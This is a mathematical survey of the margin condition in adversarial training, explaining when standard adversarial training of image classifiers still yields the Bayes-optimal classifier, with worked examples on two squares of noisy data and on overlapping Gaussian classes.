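# The margin condition in adversarial classification: when standard adversarial training keeps the best classifier, and whether image data satisfy it

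## What the margin condition says

The margin condition is an assumption in the theory of adversarial training, a standard method of making machine-learning classifiers resist small malicious changes to their inputs. It holds when no change within the adversary's size limit can turn an input into a true member of another class. The classifier should then label an input the same way before and after any such change. If the condition fails, some altered inputs belong to another class, and the method trains the classifier to mislabel them.

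An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed each pixel value of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified it differently. They also altered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the same kind of network on both clean and altered digits reduced that error to 17.9%.

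The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. For example, adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit is a change of 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the adversary can make, measured in the chosen norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, set the budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

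### The standard objective

Let x be an input, y its true label and f a classifier. A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The standard risk of f is its expected loss on unperturbed inputs:

R(f) = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

The Bayes classifier, η, outputs the more probable label at every x, and no classifier has a lower error on unperturbed data. Its error can still be above zero. For example, if a tenth of the inputs at some x have the less probable label, it misclassifies that tenth.

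Adversarial training replaces the loss at x by the worst loss nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a problem with two layers. One chooses f to minimize

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ its size. The inner maximum is the attack. In practice a program nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget, and repeats. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the network to lower the loss on the inputs that the attack has found. With the 0-or-1 penalty, the whole expression equals one minus the robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which f gives the original label under every permitted perturbation.

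The label y in this formula belongs to x, but the classifier must also output it at x + δ, and nobody checks that it is correct there. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", and they expected x and x + δ to share a class "for problems with well-separated classes". Croce and colleagues likewise take their budgets from earlier work, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same within them. Copying the label is popular largely because it requires little information. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out, computing the loss at x takes only the classifier and the correct label of x.

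*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) shows how the standard objective can fail when two nearby points have different true classes. For example, suppose the data consist of two equally frequent images, a cat and a dog, that differ by less than ε. A classifier that correctly labels both images and every image near them has an expected worst-case loss of 1, the highest possible. The adversary can change the cat image into the dog image, which the classifier correctly labels "dog", but the objective counts an error because the original image was a cat. The same happens in the other direction. A classifier that labels everything "cat" has a loss of 0 on the cat and 1 on the dog, an average of 1/2, so minimizing the standard objective favours it over the correct classifier.

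### The corrected definition

The repair that Suggala and colleagues propose begins with a base classifier g, a reference labeller whose judgment counts as the true label. For images this is usually a person. A perturbation δ within the budget is adversarial for f at x only if f was right to begin with, so that f(x) = g(x); the base classifier keeps its label, so that g(x + δ) = g(x); and f departs from it, so that f(x + δ) ≠ g(x). The adversarial risk then becomes

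E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with g(x + δ) = g(x) of loss(f(x + δ), g(x)) − loss(f(x), g(x)) ]

If f already misclassifies an input, its loss is 1 both before and after the attack. The subtraction therefore gives 0, and only the standard risk counts the error. In the example, the adversary may no longer move the cat onto the dog, because the true label changes along the way.

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already introduced an "oracle" that generates the true labels, often a group of human annotators, as a reference for judging attacks. There was still no agreement on which label to compare f(x + δ) with. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions then in use by this choice. The example of the cat and the dog shows how much the resulting risks can differ.

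| A perturbation counts as an error when f(x + δ) differs from | Risk of the classifier that is right about both | Risk of the classifier that always answers "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| f's own answer at x | 1 | 0 |
| the true label of x (standard objective) | 1 | 1/2 |
| the true label of x + δ | 0 | 1 |
| the true label of x, provided x + δ shares it and f was right at x (corrected definition) | 0 | 0 |

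The value at the bottom right is zero because the corrected risk covers only the harm that perturbations add. The always-"cat" classifier still has a standard risk of 1/2, and Suggala and colleagues minimize the two risks together. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third definition, under which a classifier identical to the truth has no adversarial risk at any budget. Later papers often call the second definition "constant-in-the-ball" and the third "exact-in-the-ball". *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) draws the same contrast: the best classifier can have zero risk under the exact version and still have positive risk under the constant one.

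It is easy to restrict the adversary to perturbations that preserve the true label when a formula gives that label. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a regression problem in which the true label is a fixed multiple of θ·x, the dot product of the input with a known direction θ. Any perturbation perpendicular to θ leaves the label unchanged, so the restriction can be stated mathematically, whereas most work on classification leaves it informal. Photographs have no such formula, so someone would have to judge every candidate image that the attack tries, many times over for each training example. Practitioners therefore keep the standard objective and assume that the true label doesn't change within ε, an assumption that the margin condition makes precise.

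### The condition and its symbols

The condition reads

Pr{ x : some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has η(x′) ≠ η(x) } = 0

Here x is an input drawn from the data, and x′ is any input within the budget ε of x, whether or not anything like it occurs in the data. η is the true label, given by the Bayes classifier in the theory; for images, a person can take the classifier's place. The set in braces contains every x with at least one differently labelled neighbour within ε. The condition requires Pr, the probability of drawing such an x, to be zero, so exceptions can exist as long as their total probability is zero.

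When the condition holds and η is used as g, the requirement g(x + δ) = g(x) in the corrected definition rules out no perturbations, except on a set of probability zero, so the standard and corrected adversaries can choose from the same perturbations. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity". Suggala and colleagues use it to prove that a Bayes classifier is still the best solution under standard adversarial training.

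The formula does not contain f, so whether the condition holds depends on the data, the norm, the budget and the reference labeller, and training cannot change it. The observed label y is also absent, so data can be noisy and still satisfy the condition, provided the *more probable* label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood.

### Why the classes must lie 2ε apart

The margin condition requires the classes to lie more than 2ε apart, which is twice the separation needed to stop the adversary from moving an image of a cat onto an image of a dog.

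Labels in regions where no data fall don't affect standard risk, so there are many Bayes classifiers, and only one of them has to satisfy the condition. Let A be the region where data fall and η labels them "cat", and B the region where data fall and η labels them "dog". Suppose a point of A and a point of B are less than 2ε apart, each with data of its own class all around it. Then the condition fails however η labels their midpoint, which is less than ε from both. If η labels the midpoint "dog", it lies within ε of the point in A and of the data close around that point, which η labels "cat" and which together have positive probability. If η labels the midpoint "cat", the same problem arises for the data around the point in B.

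Now suppose the regions lie more than 2ε apart, and let η give every input the label of the nearer region. An input within ε of a point in A is then more than ε from everything in B, so it gets the label "cat", and the condition holds. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) uses this nearest-region rule to pick one of the many Bayes classifiers. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls data r-separated when different classes lie at least 2r apart, and proves by a similar construction that some classifier is then correct everywhere within r of every data point.

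When two class regions are exactly 2ε apart, the midpoint between two facing points is within ε of both. A classifier gives that midpoint only one label, so an adversary can cause an error on at least one of the two points. The margin condition still holds if the only such points are on the facing edges of two solid regions over which the data spread smoothly, because those edges have probability zero. It fails if all the data sit on two single points that distance apart.

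The data margin is half the smallest distance between data regions of different classes. If η can be chosen freely, the margin condition amounts to a data margin of at least ε, apart from that borderline case and sets of probability zero.

Real data may fall short of this standard because of a few examples. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) quantifies the effect for tasks with two classes and no label noise. When perturbed examples keep their original labels, the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach equals the probability mass one would have to delete to leave the classes 2ε apart. If that is 3% of the data, even a classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed data has an adversarial risk of at least 3%.

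Chowdhury and Urner measure how far data fall short of the margin condition by the probability that an input lies within a given radius ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary. If that probability is at most 1%, the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk has a standard risk within one percentage point of the minimum. Small violations therefore add little standard risk, but a slight increase in ε can cause a large violation. Chowdhury and Urner also construct data with cleanly separated classes and no label noise for which any ε even slightly too large makes the classifier with the lowest standard risk and the one with the lowest adversarial risk disagree on half of all inputs.

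### When the labeller is a person

The last derivation depended entirely on being free to label empty space at will. But people can read many digits that nobody ever put in a dataset, so those digits already have fixed labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about image data in general: the images that occur in a dataset, often after cleaning and normalization, are only some of the images whose labels people agree on.

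When η is a person, the boundary between classes is wherever people draw it, and it must lie at least ε from the data. For a single image, this distance is the human margin, which Tramèr and colleagues define as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the labeller assign the image to another class.

The data margin and the human margin can differ, as an invented example shows. Suppose a 1 and a 7 differ only in the length of a one-pixel-thick bar at the top. In the dataset, the ones have bars of 0 or 1 pixels and the sevens have bars of 8 to 10, but people read a 7 as soon as the bar reaches 3 pixels. Let the budget be 3 pixels in the L0 norm. The classes lie 7 pixels apart, so the data margin is 3.5, and a freely chosen η can satisfy the condition by placing the boundary between 4 and 5 pixels. But adding two pixels to a 1 with a 1-pixel bar makes people read it as a 7. Its human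 margin is 2, which is less than the budget, so the condition fails if η represents human judgment.

A network trained on these digits with the standard objective would learn to classify a bar of 4 pixels as a 1. This would not lower its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unperturbed test images, because the test set contains no such bar. The error would appear only if someone tested the network on a digit from the gap and compared its answer with a person's. A wide data margin is therefore good evidence that robustness need not reduce accuracy on the dataset, but much weaker evidence that a robust network labels perturbed images as people do. Measuring the human margin directly requires experiments with human viewers, since distances between classes in a dataset bear directly only on the data margin.

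The human condition is the stronger of the two as long as people assign every image to some class. The midpoint argument applies to their labels as it does to any other η, so their labels can satisfy the condition only if the data regions also lie 2ε apart. But people sometimes find an image unrecognizable. Tramèr and colleagues put such images into a "garbage class" and do not count them as a change of class, so the human condition can hold even when the data regions are less than 2ε apart. For example, suppose two different digits are 1.5ε apart with only scribble between them. Neither can be turned into the other within the budget, so both have a human margin above ε, but the standard objective still requires two different labels for the scribble halfway between them. The human condition remains strictly stronger only if "unrecognizable" counts as a label of its own.

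### Whether people notice is a separate matter

The margin condition concerns whether a perturbation changes an image's class, not whether people can see it. Accounts of adversarial examples tend to focus on changes too small to see. These changes don't violate the condition, because people who cannot notice a perturbation give the image the same label as before. A network that changes its answer on such an image has made a mistake that adversarial training should correct. The one difficult case is an image that people already hesitated to label, where even a tiny change might alter their decision.

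Many visible perturbations are also harmless. A change of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST is easy to see, but the pixels carry little information beyond ink or no ink, and Goodfellow and colleagues observe that people read the altered digits without difficulty. A budget below the threshold of perception is therefore safe for a human η, but often smaller than it needs to be.

A perturbation violates the condition if it makes people see something else in the image, and its norm alone does not determine whether it does. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change of 19 in the L2 norm. They then added random noise of the same L2 norm to the original, which left the goldfinch in the picture. Because the formula refers to *some* x′ within ε, the pineapple image is enough to make this photograph count against the condition at an L2 budget of 19,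 however many perturbations of the same size are harmless. The condition fails if such photographs together have positive probability.

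## The theorem worked out on two squares of noisy data

Suggala and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Each input is a point drawn uniformly from two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A point in the right-hand square has the label +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. In the left-hand square, these probabilities are reversed.

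The Bayes classifier predicts +1 on the right square and −1 on the left. It is wrong on the 30% of inputs with the rarer label in their square. The facing edges of the squares are at −1 and 1 on the horizontal axis, so the squares are 2 apart in the L∞ norm and the data margin is 1. Suggala and colleagues extend the classifier to the empty space by predicting +1 where the horizontal coordinate is at least 0 and −1 elsewhere. This version of the Bayes classifier satisfies the margin condition for every L∞ budget up to 1.

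### The weight λ and the four theorems

Let G(f) be the loss that the adversary adds to the ordinary loss of a classifier f:

G(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) − loss(f(x), y) ]

Suggala and colleagues study the joint risk R(f) + λG(f), where R is the standard risk and λ ≥ 0 weights the added loss G. At λ = 0, only the standard risk remains. At λ = 1, the standard risk cancels the term subtracted in G(f), leaving the standard objective of adversarial training. Between 0 and 1, the joint risk is an average of the clean loss and the worst-case loss, with weights 1 − λ and λ. Above 1, the clean loss has a negative weight.

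Their four theorems differ in the label that the adversary's target must keep and in the perturbations allowed.

| Theorem | Label kept | Perturbations allowed | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | that of the base classifier, itself a Bayes classifier | those within ε that preserve this label | none about margins | every minimizer is a Bayes classifier, for any λ |
| 2 | that of the Bayes classifier | all within ε | margin condition | the same |
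| 3 | the observed label y | all within ε | margin condition | the same |
| 4 | either of the last two | all within ε | no Bayes classifier satisfies the margin condition | for large enough λ, no minimizer is a Bayes classifier |

Theorem 3 is the one that covers standard adversarial training, since practitioners have only the observed labels.

### Why every minimizer is a Bayes classifier

Theorem 3 has a short proof for the 0-or-1 loss. If a Bayes classifier η satisfies the margin condition, then for every input x outside a set of probability zero, η gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of radius ε around x. The adversary cannot change that answer, so the loss is the same before and after the attack. This holds even when the label is noisy. A point in the right square with the rare label −1 counts as an error both times, so the difference in loss is zero. Hence G(η) = 0, and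 the joint risk of η equals the Bayes error, which is 0.3 for the two squares.

No classifier can have a negative G, because the adversary may always choose δ = 0 and leave the input alone.

Now let f be a classifier that disagrees with η on a set of inputs with positive probability. On those inputs f gives the less probable label, so its standard risk is higher. In the two squares, each disputed input has an error probability of 0.7 instead of 0.3, and a classifier that disagrees with η on a tenth of all inputs has a standard risk of 0.34. (Suggala and colleagues assume that inputs whose two labels are exactly equally likely have total probability zero.) Putting these facts together gives

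R(f) + λG(f) ≥ R(f) > R(η) = R(η) + λG(η)

and so f cannot be a minimizer. The same argument proves Theorem 2, with η(x) in place of y. For Theorem 1 it needs no margin condition, because the restriction on the adversary already makes the added loss of the base classifier zero.

The inequality also shows which Bayes classifiers the training selects. If λ is above zero, a minimizer must have G = 0 as well as the lowest standard risk, so it must satisfy the margin condition. Every vertical dividing line in the gap between −1 and 1 has the same standard risk. Of these, only the lines between −0.5 and 0.5 minimize the joint risk when the budget is 0.5, and only the line at 0 does when the budget is 1.

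### When the budget exceeds the margin

Suppose the budget is larger than 1 and the dividing line stays at 0. Points in the right square with a horizontal coordinate below ε can now cross the line. For budgets up to 3 they make up a fraction (ε − 1)/2 of the square, and the left square is its mirror image. A crossing adds an error only if the classifier was right to begin with, which has probability 0.7. The added loss is therefore 0.7 × (ε − 1)/2, and the joint risk is

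0.3 + 0.35λ(ε − 1)

A constant classifier, for example one that always outputs +1, has a standard risk of 0.5. Its added loss is zero at every budget because no perturbation changes its output. The two joint risks are equal when λ(ε − 1) = 4/7. For the standard objective (λ = 1), that is ε = 11/7, or about 1.57.

| Budget ε | Line at 0, λ = 0.5 | Line at 0, λ = 1 | Line at 0, λ = 5 | Constant classifier, any λ |
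|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1.25 | 0.344 | 0.388 | 0.738 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.475 | 1.175 | 0.500 |
| 1.75 | 0.431 | 0.563 | 1.613 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.650 | 2.050 | 0.500 |

The margin condition fails as soon as ε exceeds 1, but at λ = 1 the Bayes classifier still has a lower joint risk than the constant classifier until ε reaches 1.57. The midpoint argument rules out a third classifier that beats both. If a positive example (label +1) and a negative one (label −1) lie at most 2ε apart, the adversary can cause an error on at least one of them. So if we can pair off a probability mass M of positive examples with an equal mass of negative ones, each pair at most 2ε apart, every classifier has a worst-case error of at least M.

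For ε above 1, any two points in the same square are close enough to pair. In the right square, the mass of 0.15 with label −1 pairs with positive examples, and the left square contributes another 0.15 in the same way. Across the gap, positive examples in a strip of width 2(ε − 1) along the inner edge of the right square pair with negative examples in the matching strip of the left square, which adds 0.35(ε − 1). The total equals the worst-case error of the Bayes classifier, so no classifier can have a lower one.

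The right square must contain enough positive examples for both uses, which it does up to ε = 11/7. Below that value some examples are left over, and they can come from anywhere beyond the strips. An optimal classifier must classify these examples correctly under every perturbation. Their neighbourhoods cover both squares, so every minimizer is still a Bayes classifier. At λ = 1, therefore, the margin condition is sufficient but not necessary for the theorem's conclusion. Above 11/7 one can pair off all the examples, so the lowest possible worst-case error is 0.5, which the constant classifier attains. The standard risk of the best solution then jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, no better than guessing.

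With label noise, this jump occurs at a smaller ε. If the more probable label has probability q in each square, the same calculation gives a jump at ε = 3 − 1/q, which is 2 for noise-free labels (q = 1) and about 1.18 for q = 0.55. Noisier labels reduce the Bayes classifier's advantage on clean inputs, so a smaller added loss cancels it.

### How far Theorem 4 reaches

Suggala and colleagues' Theorem 4, "Necessity of margin", is a partial converse. Let p be the smallest probability, over all Bayes classifiers, of drawing an input that violates the margin condition. On such an input, the Bayes classifier is correct at least half the time, and whenever it is correct the adversary can make it wrong, which adds 1 to the loss. Every Bayes classifier therefore has an added loss of at least p/2 and a joint risk of at least λp/2. A constant classifier has a joint risk of at most 1. If λ is greater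 than 2/p, the constant classifier has a lower joint risk than any Bayes classifier, so no Bayes classifier minimizes the joint risk.

Since p is a probability, 2/p is at least 2, so this proof doesn't cover λ = 1. For the two squares with a budget of 1.5, p is 0.25 and the proof requires λ above 8. Direct calculation shows that the constant classifier beats every Bayes classifier once λ exceeds 8/7, or about 1.14. At λ = 1, the Bayes classifier is still the best solution. The proof also assumes without proof that p is positive, although the lower limit of infinitely many positive numbers can be zero.

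Keeping the Bayes error in the lower bound, instead of dropping it, settles some cases with λ = 1. The constant classifier that always predicts the more common label has risk at most 1/2. Comparing the bound with this risk shows that no Bayes classifier minimizes the standard objective if p is greater than one minus twice the Bayes error. For the two squares, this condition holds when ε is above 1.8, though the exact threshold is 1.57.

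Without the margin condition, we have to work out the effect of the standard objective for each problem or family of problems. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) do this for a broad family of overlapping classes in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They assume that data can occur everywhere and that one label becomes more probable than the other at a definite rate as an input crosses the Bayes boundary. Under these assumptions, the margin condition fails at every positive budget. They prove that, within any bounded region, the classifier that minimizes the standard objective differs from the Bayes classifier only near the Bayes boundary. The differences lie within a constant times ε of the boundary if it is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it may have corners. The two squares are not in this family because the gap contains no data.

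### The logistic loss

Gradient methods cannot minimize the 0-or-1 loss because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so networks train on a surrogate loss instead. The classifier outputs a score f(x), the sign of the score is the predicted label, and the loss is φ(y·f(x)) for some well-behaved function φ. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))).

Theorems 1 to 3 also hold for the logistic loss if the probability of the label +1 differs from 1/2 by more than some fixed γ > 0 at almost every input. In the two squares it differs by 0.2, so any γ below 0.2 works. With no adversary, the best score under logistic loss is the logarithm of the odds of the label +1, which in the right square is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If the probabilities came arbitrarily close to 1/2, the best scores would come arbitrarily close to 0, where the predicted label flips. The assumption prevents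 this by keeping the scores at least ξ = log((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) away from 0.

The proof is again by contradiction. Suppose that a minimizer f is not a Bayes classifier. Wherever f's score for the more probable label is below ξ, move it slightly towards ξ. The standard logistic loss falls because every changed score is now closer to its best value. Suggala and colleagues use the margin condition to show that the added loss does not rise. The altered classifier therefore has a lower joint risk than f, so f is not a minimizer.

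This result concerns exact minimizers, but training only approaches one. A surrogate loss is consistent if approaching its minimum guarantees approaching the minimum error rate. Without an adversary, the logistic loss is consistent, as is any convex loss with a negative slope at zero. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss is consistent for all data distributions when there is an adversary.

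Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a short counterexample in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. The data fill a ball, both labels are equally likely everywhere, and the adversary can move any point to any other. Let the score be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. As n grows, the worst-case logistic loss approaches log 2, the lowest possible value. But the adversary can always move a point to where the score has the wrong sign, so the error under attack is 1 for every n, while a constant classifier has an error of 1/2.

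Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution exactly when

inf over α of ½(φ(α) + φ(−α)) < φ(0)

In other words, when the two labels are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of 0. No convex loss meets this requirement, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0). The ramp loss, for example, does meet it. This loss is 1 for scores up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores.

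Awasthi, Frank and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), that no continuous surrogate is consistent under attack without assumptions about the data. They also refuted a consistency claim in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020). But they counted a score of exactly 0 as an error whichever label was true. Meunier and colleagues object that under this convention no convex loss is consistent, even without an adversary.

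### Logistic training inside and outside the margin

The ball counterexample has label probabilities of exactly 1/2, which the γ assumption rules out. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* already contained a hint that such an assumption helps. For linear models, convex losses can be calibrated, a version of consistency at a single input, if the label noise is low enough. Meunier and colleagues show that every loss that is consistent in the ordinary setting stays consistent under attack if some classifier has zero error under attack. Their result covers noise-free data with a sufficient margin, but not the two squares, where the error is never below 0.3.

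*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a criterion that also covers noisy data, provided the inputs have a probability density. A convex loss that is consistent without attacks is also consistent under attack exactly when the classifier with the lowest error under attack is unique in the following sense: if two classifiers both achieve that lowest error, so does every classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives the equivalent condition that, for at least one worst-case attack, the perturbed inputs have zero probability of landing where the two labels are equally likely.

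Data that satisfy the margin condition pass this test. The adversary cannot raise the best classifier's error, so leaving every input unchanged is already a worst-case attack. Suggala and colleagues also assume that ties between labels have probability zero. When the margin condition holds, it is therefore enough to approach the minimum of the logistic objective.

For the two squares, one can calculate how the logistic loss limits the error under attack. With a budget of at most 1, the lowest worst-case logistic loss is 0.611, which a classifier attains by scoring 0.85 to the right of the line at 0 and −0.85 to the left. Suppose the adversary can push the score of a point in the right square to 0 or below. The expected logistic loss at that point is then at least log 2 = 0.693, which is 0.082 above the minimum, while the error probability is at most 0.7 above its minimum. The excess error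 under attack is therefore at most 0.7/0.082, or about 8.5, times the excess logistic loss. If training brings the loss within 0.001 of its minimum, the error under attack is at most 0.3085. Frank proves such proportional bounds for all data whose label probabilities stay a fixed distance from 1/2 under the worst attack.

The guarantee no longer holds just outside the margin, at a budget of 1.5. All vertical dividing lines between −0.5 and 0.5 are then equally good, with an error of 0.475 under attack. Another classifier can agree with these lines outside the strip between −0.5 and 0.5 but assign +1 to a thin band at the strip's left edge and −1 to the rest of the strip. An attack can then move points near the inner edge of the right square to a −1 in the strip, and points near the inner edge of the left square to a +1. The error under attack rises to 0.65, so Frank's uniqueness criterion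 fails.

Logistic training can end up close to such a classifier. One of the exact minimizers of the worst-case logistic loss has a score of 0 throughout the strip, and replacing those zeros with tiny scores of mixed sign barely raises the loss. The error on clean inputs stays at 0.3 because the strip contains no data.

A simple remedy, from Li and Telgarsky's *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023), is to move the threshold at which the score turns into a label. If all the scores in the strip lie between −0.01 and 0.01, answering +1 only for scores above 0.02 gives the whole strip one label and brings the error back to 0.475. Li and Telgarsky prove that with the best threshold, the excess error under attack is at most a constant times the square root of the excess logistic loss, for any label noise and with or without a margin.

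### From the objective to a trained classifier

Theorem 3 assumes unlimited data, an adversary that always finds the worst perturbation, and a free choice among all measurable classifiers (in practice, any rule at all). Under these assumptions and the margin condition, minimizing the standard adversarial training objective does not reduce clean accuracy. If a network trained on such data still loses accuracy, the cause must be limited data, a restricted model or imperfect optimization.

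Networks compute continuous functions, and Li and Telgarsky prove that continuous scores can come arbitrarily close to the lowest risk under attack, so continuity by itself is no obstacle. Much smaller families of classifiers may not come as close. Suggala and colleagues used one such family, linear classifiers, in their own experiment. They drew 100,000 samples from the two squares and minimized the joint risk by gradient descent. For budgets up to 1, the standard risk of the resulting classifier was 0.3. For larger budgets, it rose if λ was large and stayed at 0.3 if λ was small, as in the calculation above.

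Theorem 3 does not guarantee this result for linear classifiers. Let the score be w times the horizontal coordinate. With the logistic loss and λ = 1, the slope of the objective as w rises from 0 is (ε − 0.8)/2. When the budget ε is above 0.8, the best weight is therefore 0, so the classifier is constant, even though the margin condition holds for budgets up to 1. But any positive w puts the dividing line at 0 and gives the same answers as the Bayes classifier. If gradient descent stops at a small positive w, the classifier still has a standard risk of 0.3, which may be why the experiment shows no loss of accuracy for budgets between 0.8 and 1.

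## The cost of failure for two overlapping Gaussian classes

The two squares satisfy the margin condition for budgets up to 1 because a gap separates them. Many statistical models of data have no such gap. A common one gives each class a normal (Gaussian) distribution. An input x with label y, either +1 or −1, has mean yμ and variance 1 in every direction, and a fraction π of all inputs have the label +1. Both distributions extend over the whole space, so for every ε above 0, an input falls within ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary with positive probability, and the margin condition fails. Suggala and colleagues' guarantee for standard adversarial training therefore does not apply, but one can calculate exactly what the training does in this model.

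### The best classifier under attack

Let q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is 0 when the classes are equally large and positive when the label +1 is the rarer one. The Bayes classifier is sign(x·μ − q/2). Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derived the classifier with the lowest error under attack for any L2 budget ε below ‖μ‖, the Euclidean length of μ:

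sign( x·μ [1 − ε/‖μ‖]₊ − q/2 )

The subscript + means that a negative value in the brackets becomes 0. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal had already analyzed classes of equal size in 2019.

The formula is easiest to understand in one dimension, with μ positive and a classifier that answers +1 above a threshold c. The adversary can lower any input x from the positive class by ε, so the classifier gets it wrong under attack whenever x ≤ c + ε. The error rate on this class is the same as it would be without an adversary if the class had mean μ − ε. By symmetry, the negative class behaves as if its mean were −(μ − ε). The attack therefore has the same effect on error as moving each class a distance ε towards the other, and the best threshold changes from q/(2μ) to q/(2(μ − ε)).

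Dobriban and colleagues still have to rule out classifiers with curved boundaries or several separate regions. They use the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it grows by ε in every direction. They replace each of a classifier's two decision regions with a half-space that causes the same error on clean inputs and no more error under attack. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests, the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. Trimming their overlap gives a linear classifier at least as good as the original.

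### Equal and unequal class sizes

When the classes are equally large, q is 0 and the two formulas describe the same classifier. Take one dimension with μ = 2 and ε = 1. About 15.7% of inputs lie within 1 of the boundary at 0, so the margin condition fails by a wide measure. Yet the Bayes classifier, with a standard risk of 2.3%, also has the lowest possible error under attack, 15.9%. The bound by Chowdhury and Urner would have allowed adversarial training to add up to 15.7 percentage points to the standard risk, and it adds none. (Theorem 4 still holds, since a constant classifier has a lower joint risk once λ exceeds about 3.5.)

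Now let the positive class make up a fifth of the data, so that π = 0.2 and q = ln 4. The Bayes threshold is 0.347, where the two classes, weighted by their sizes, are equally dense. With an adversary that has a budget of 1, the best threshold depends instead on the weighted densities of the negative class one unit to the left of the threshold and the positive class one unit to the right. For the Bayes threshold, these points are −0.653 and 1.347, and the negative class is twice as dense at the first as the positive class is at the second. Moving the threshold to the right therefore protects more inputs than it exposes, until the two densities become equal at a threshold of 0.693.

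| Budget ε | Best threshold under attack | Standard risk | Clean error on the rare class | Clean error on the common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 1.74% | 4.9% | 0.95% |
| 0.25 | 0.396 | 1.75% | 5.4% | 0.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 1.79% | 6.2% | 0.69% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 2.20% | 9.6% | 0.35% |
| 1.5 | 1.386 | 5.42% | 27.0% | 0.04% |

At a budget of ε = 1, the new threshold reduces the error under attack from 12.3% to 11.2% but raises the standard risk from 1.74% to 2.20%, with all the added errors falling on the rare class. As ε approaches 2, the threshold grows without limit and the standard risk approaches 20%, because the classifier ends up labelling everything as the common class. More data or a larger network would not help, since the formula already assumes full knowledge of the distribution.

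Without an adversary, class imbalance lowers the Bayes error from 2.28% for equal classes to 1.74% here. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) show in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that adversarial training can reverse this effect. In the one-dimensional model, the reversal happens once ε exceeds μ/2. At ε = 1.5, for example, the classifier that is best under attack has a standard risk of 2.28% for equal classes but 5.42% for the unequal ones.

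### Why equal sizes are not always enough

Equal class sizes protect the Bayes classifier only if the variance is the same in every direction. For classes with a common covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier under attack is still linear, as *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) explains, but its direction can change. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the direction for equal classes and an L2 adversary as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ solves

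τ ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε

With no adversary, τ is 0 and this is the Bayes direction.

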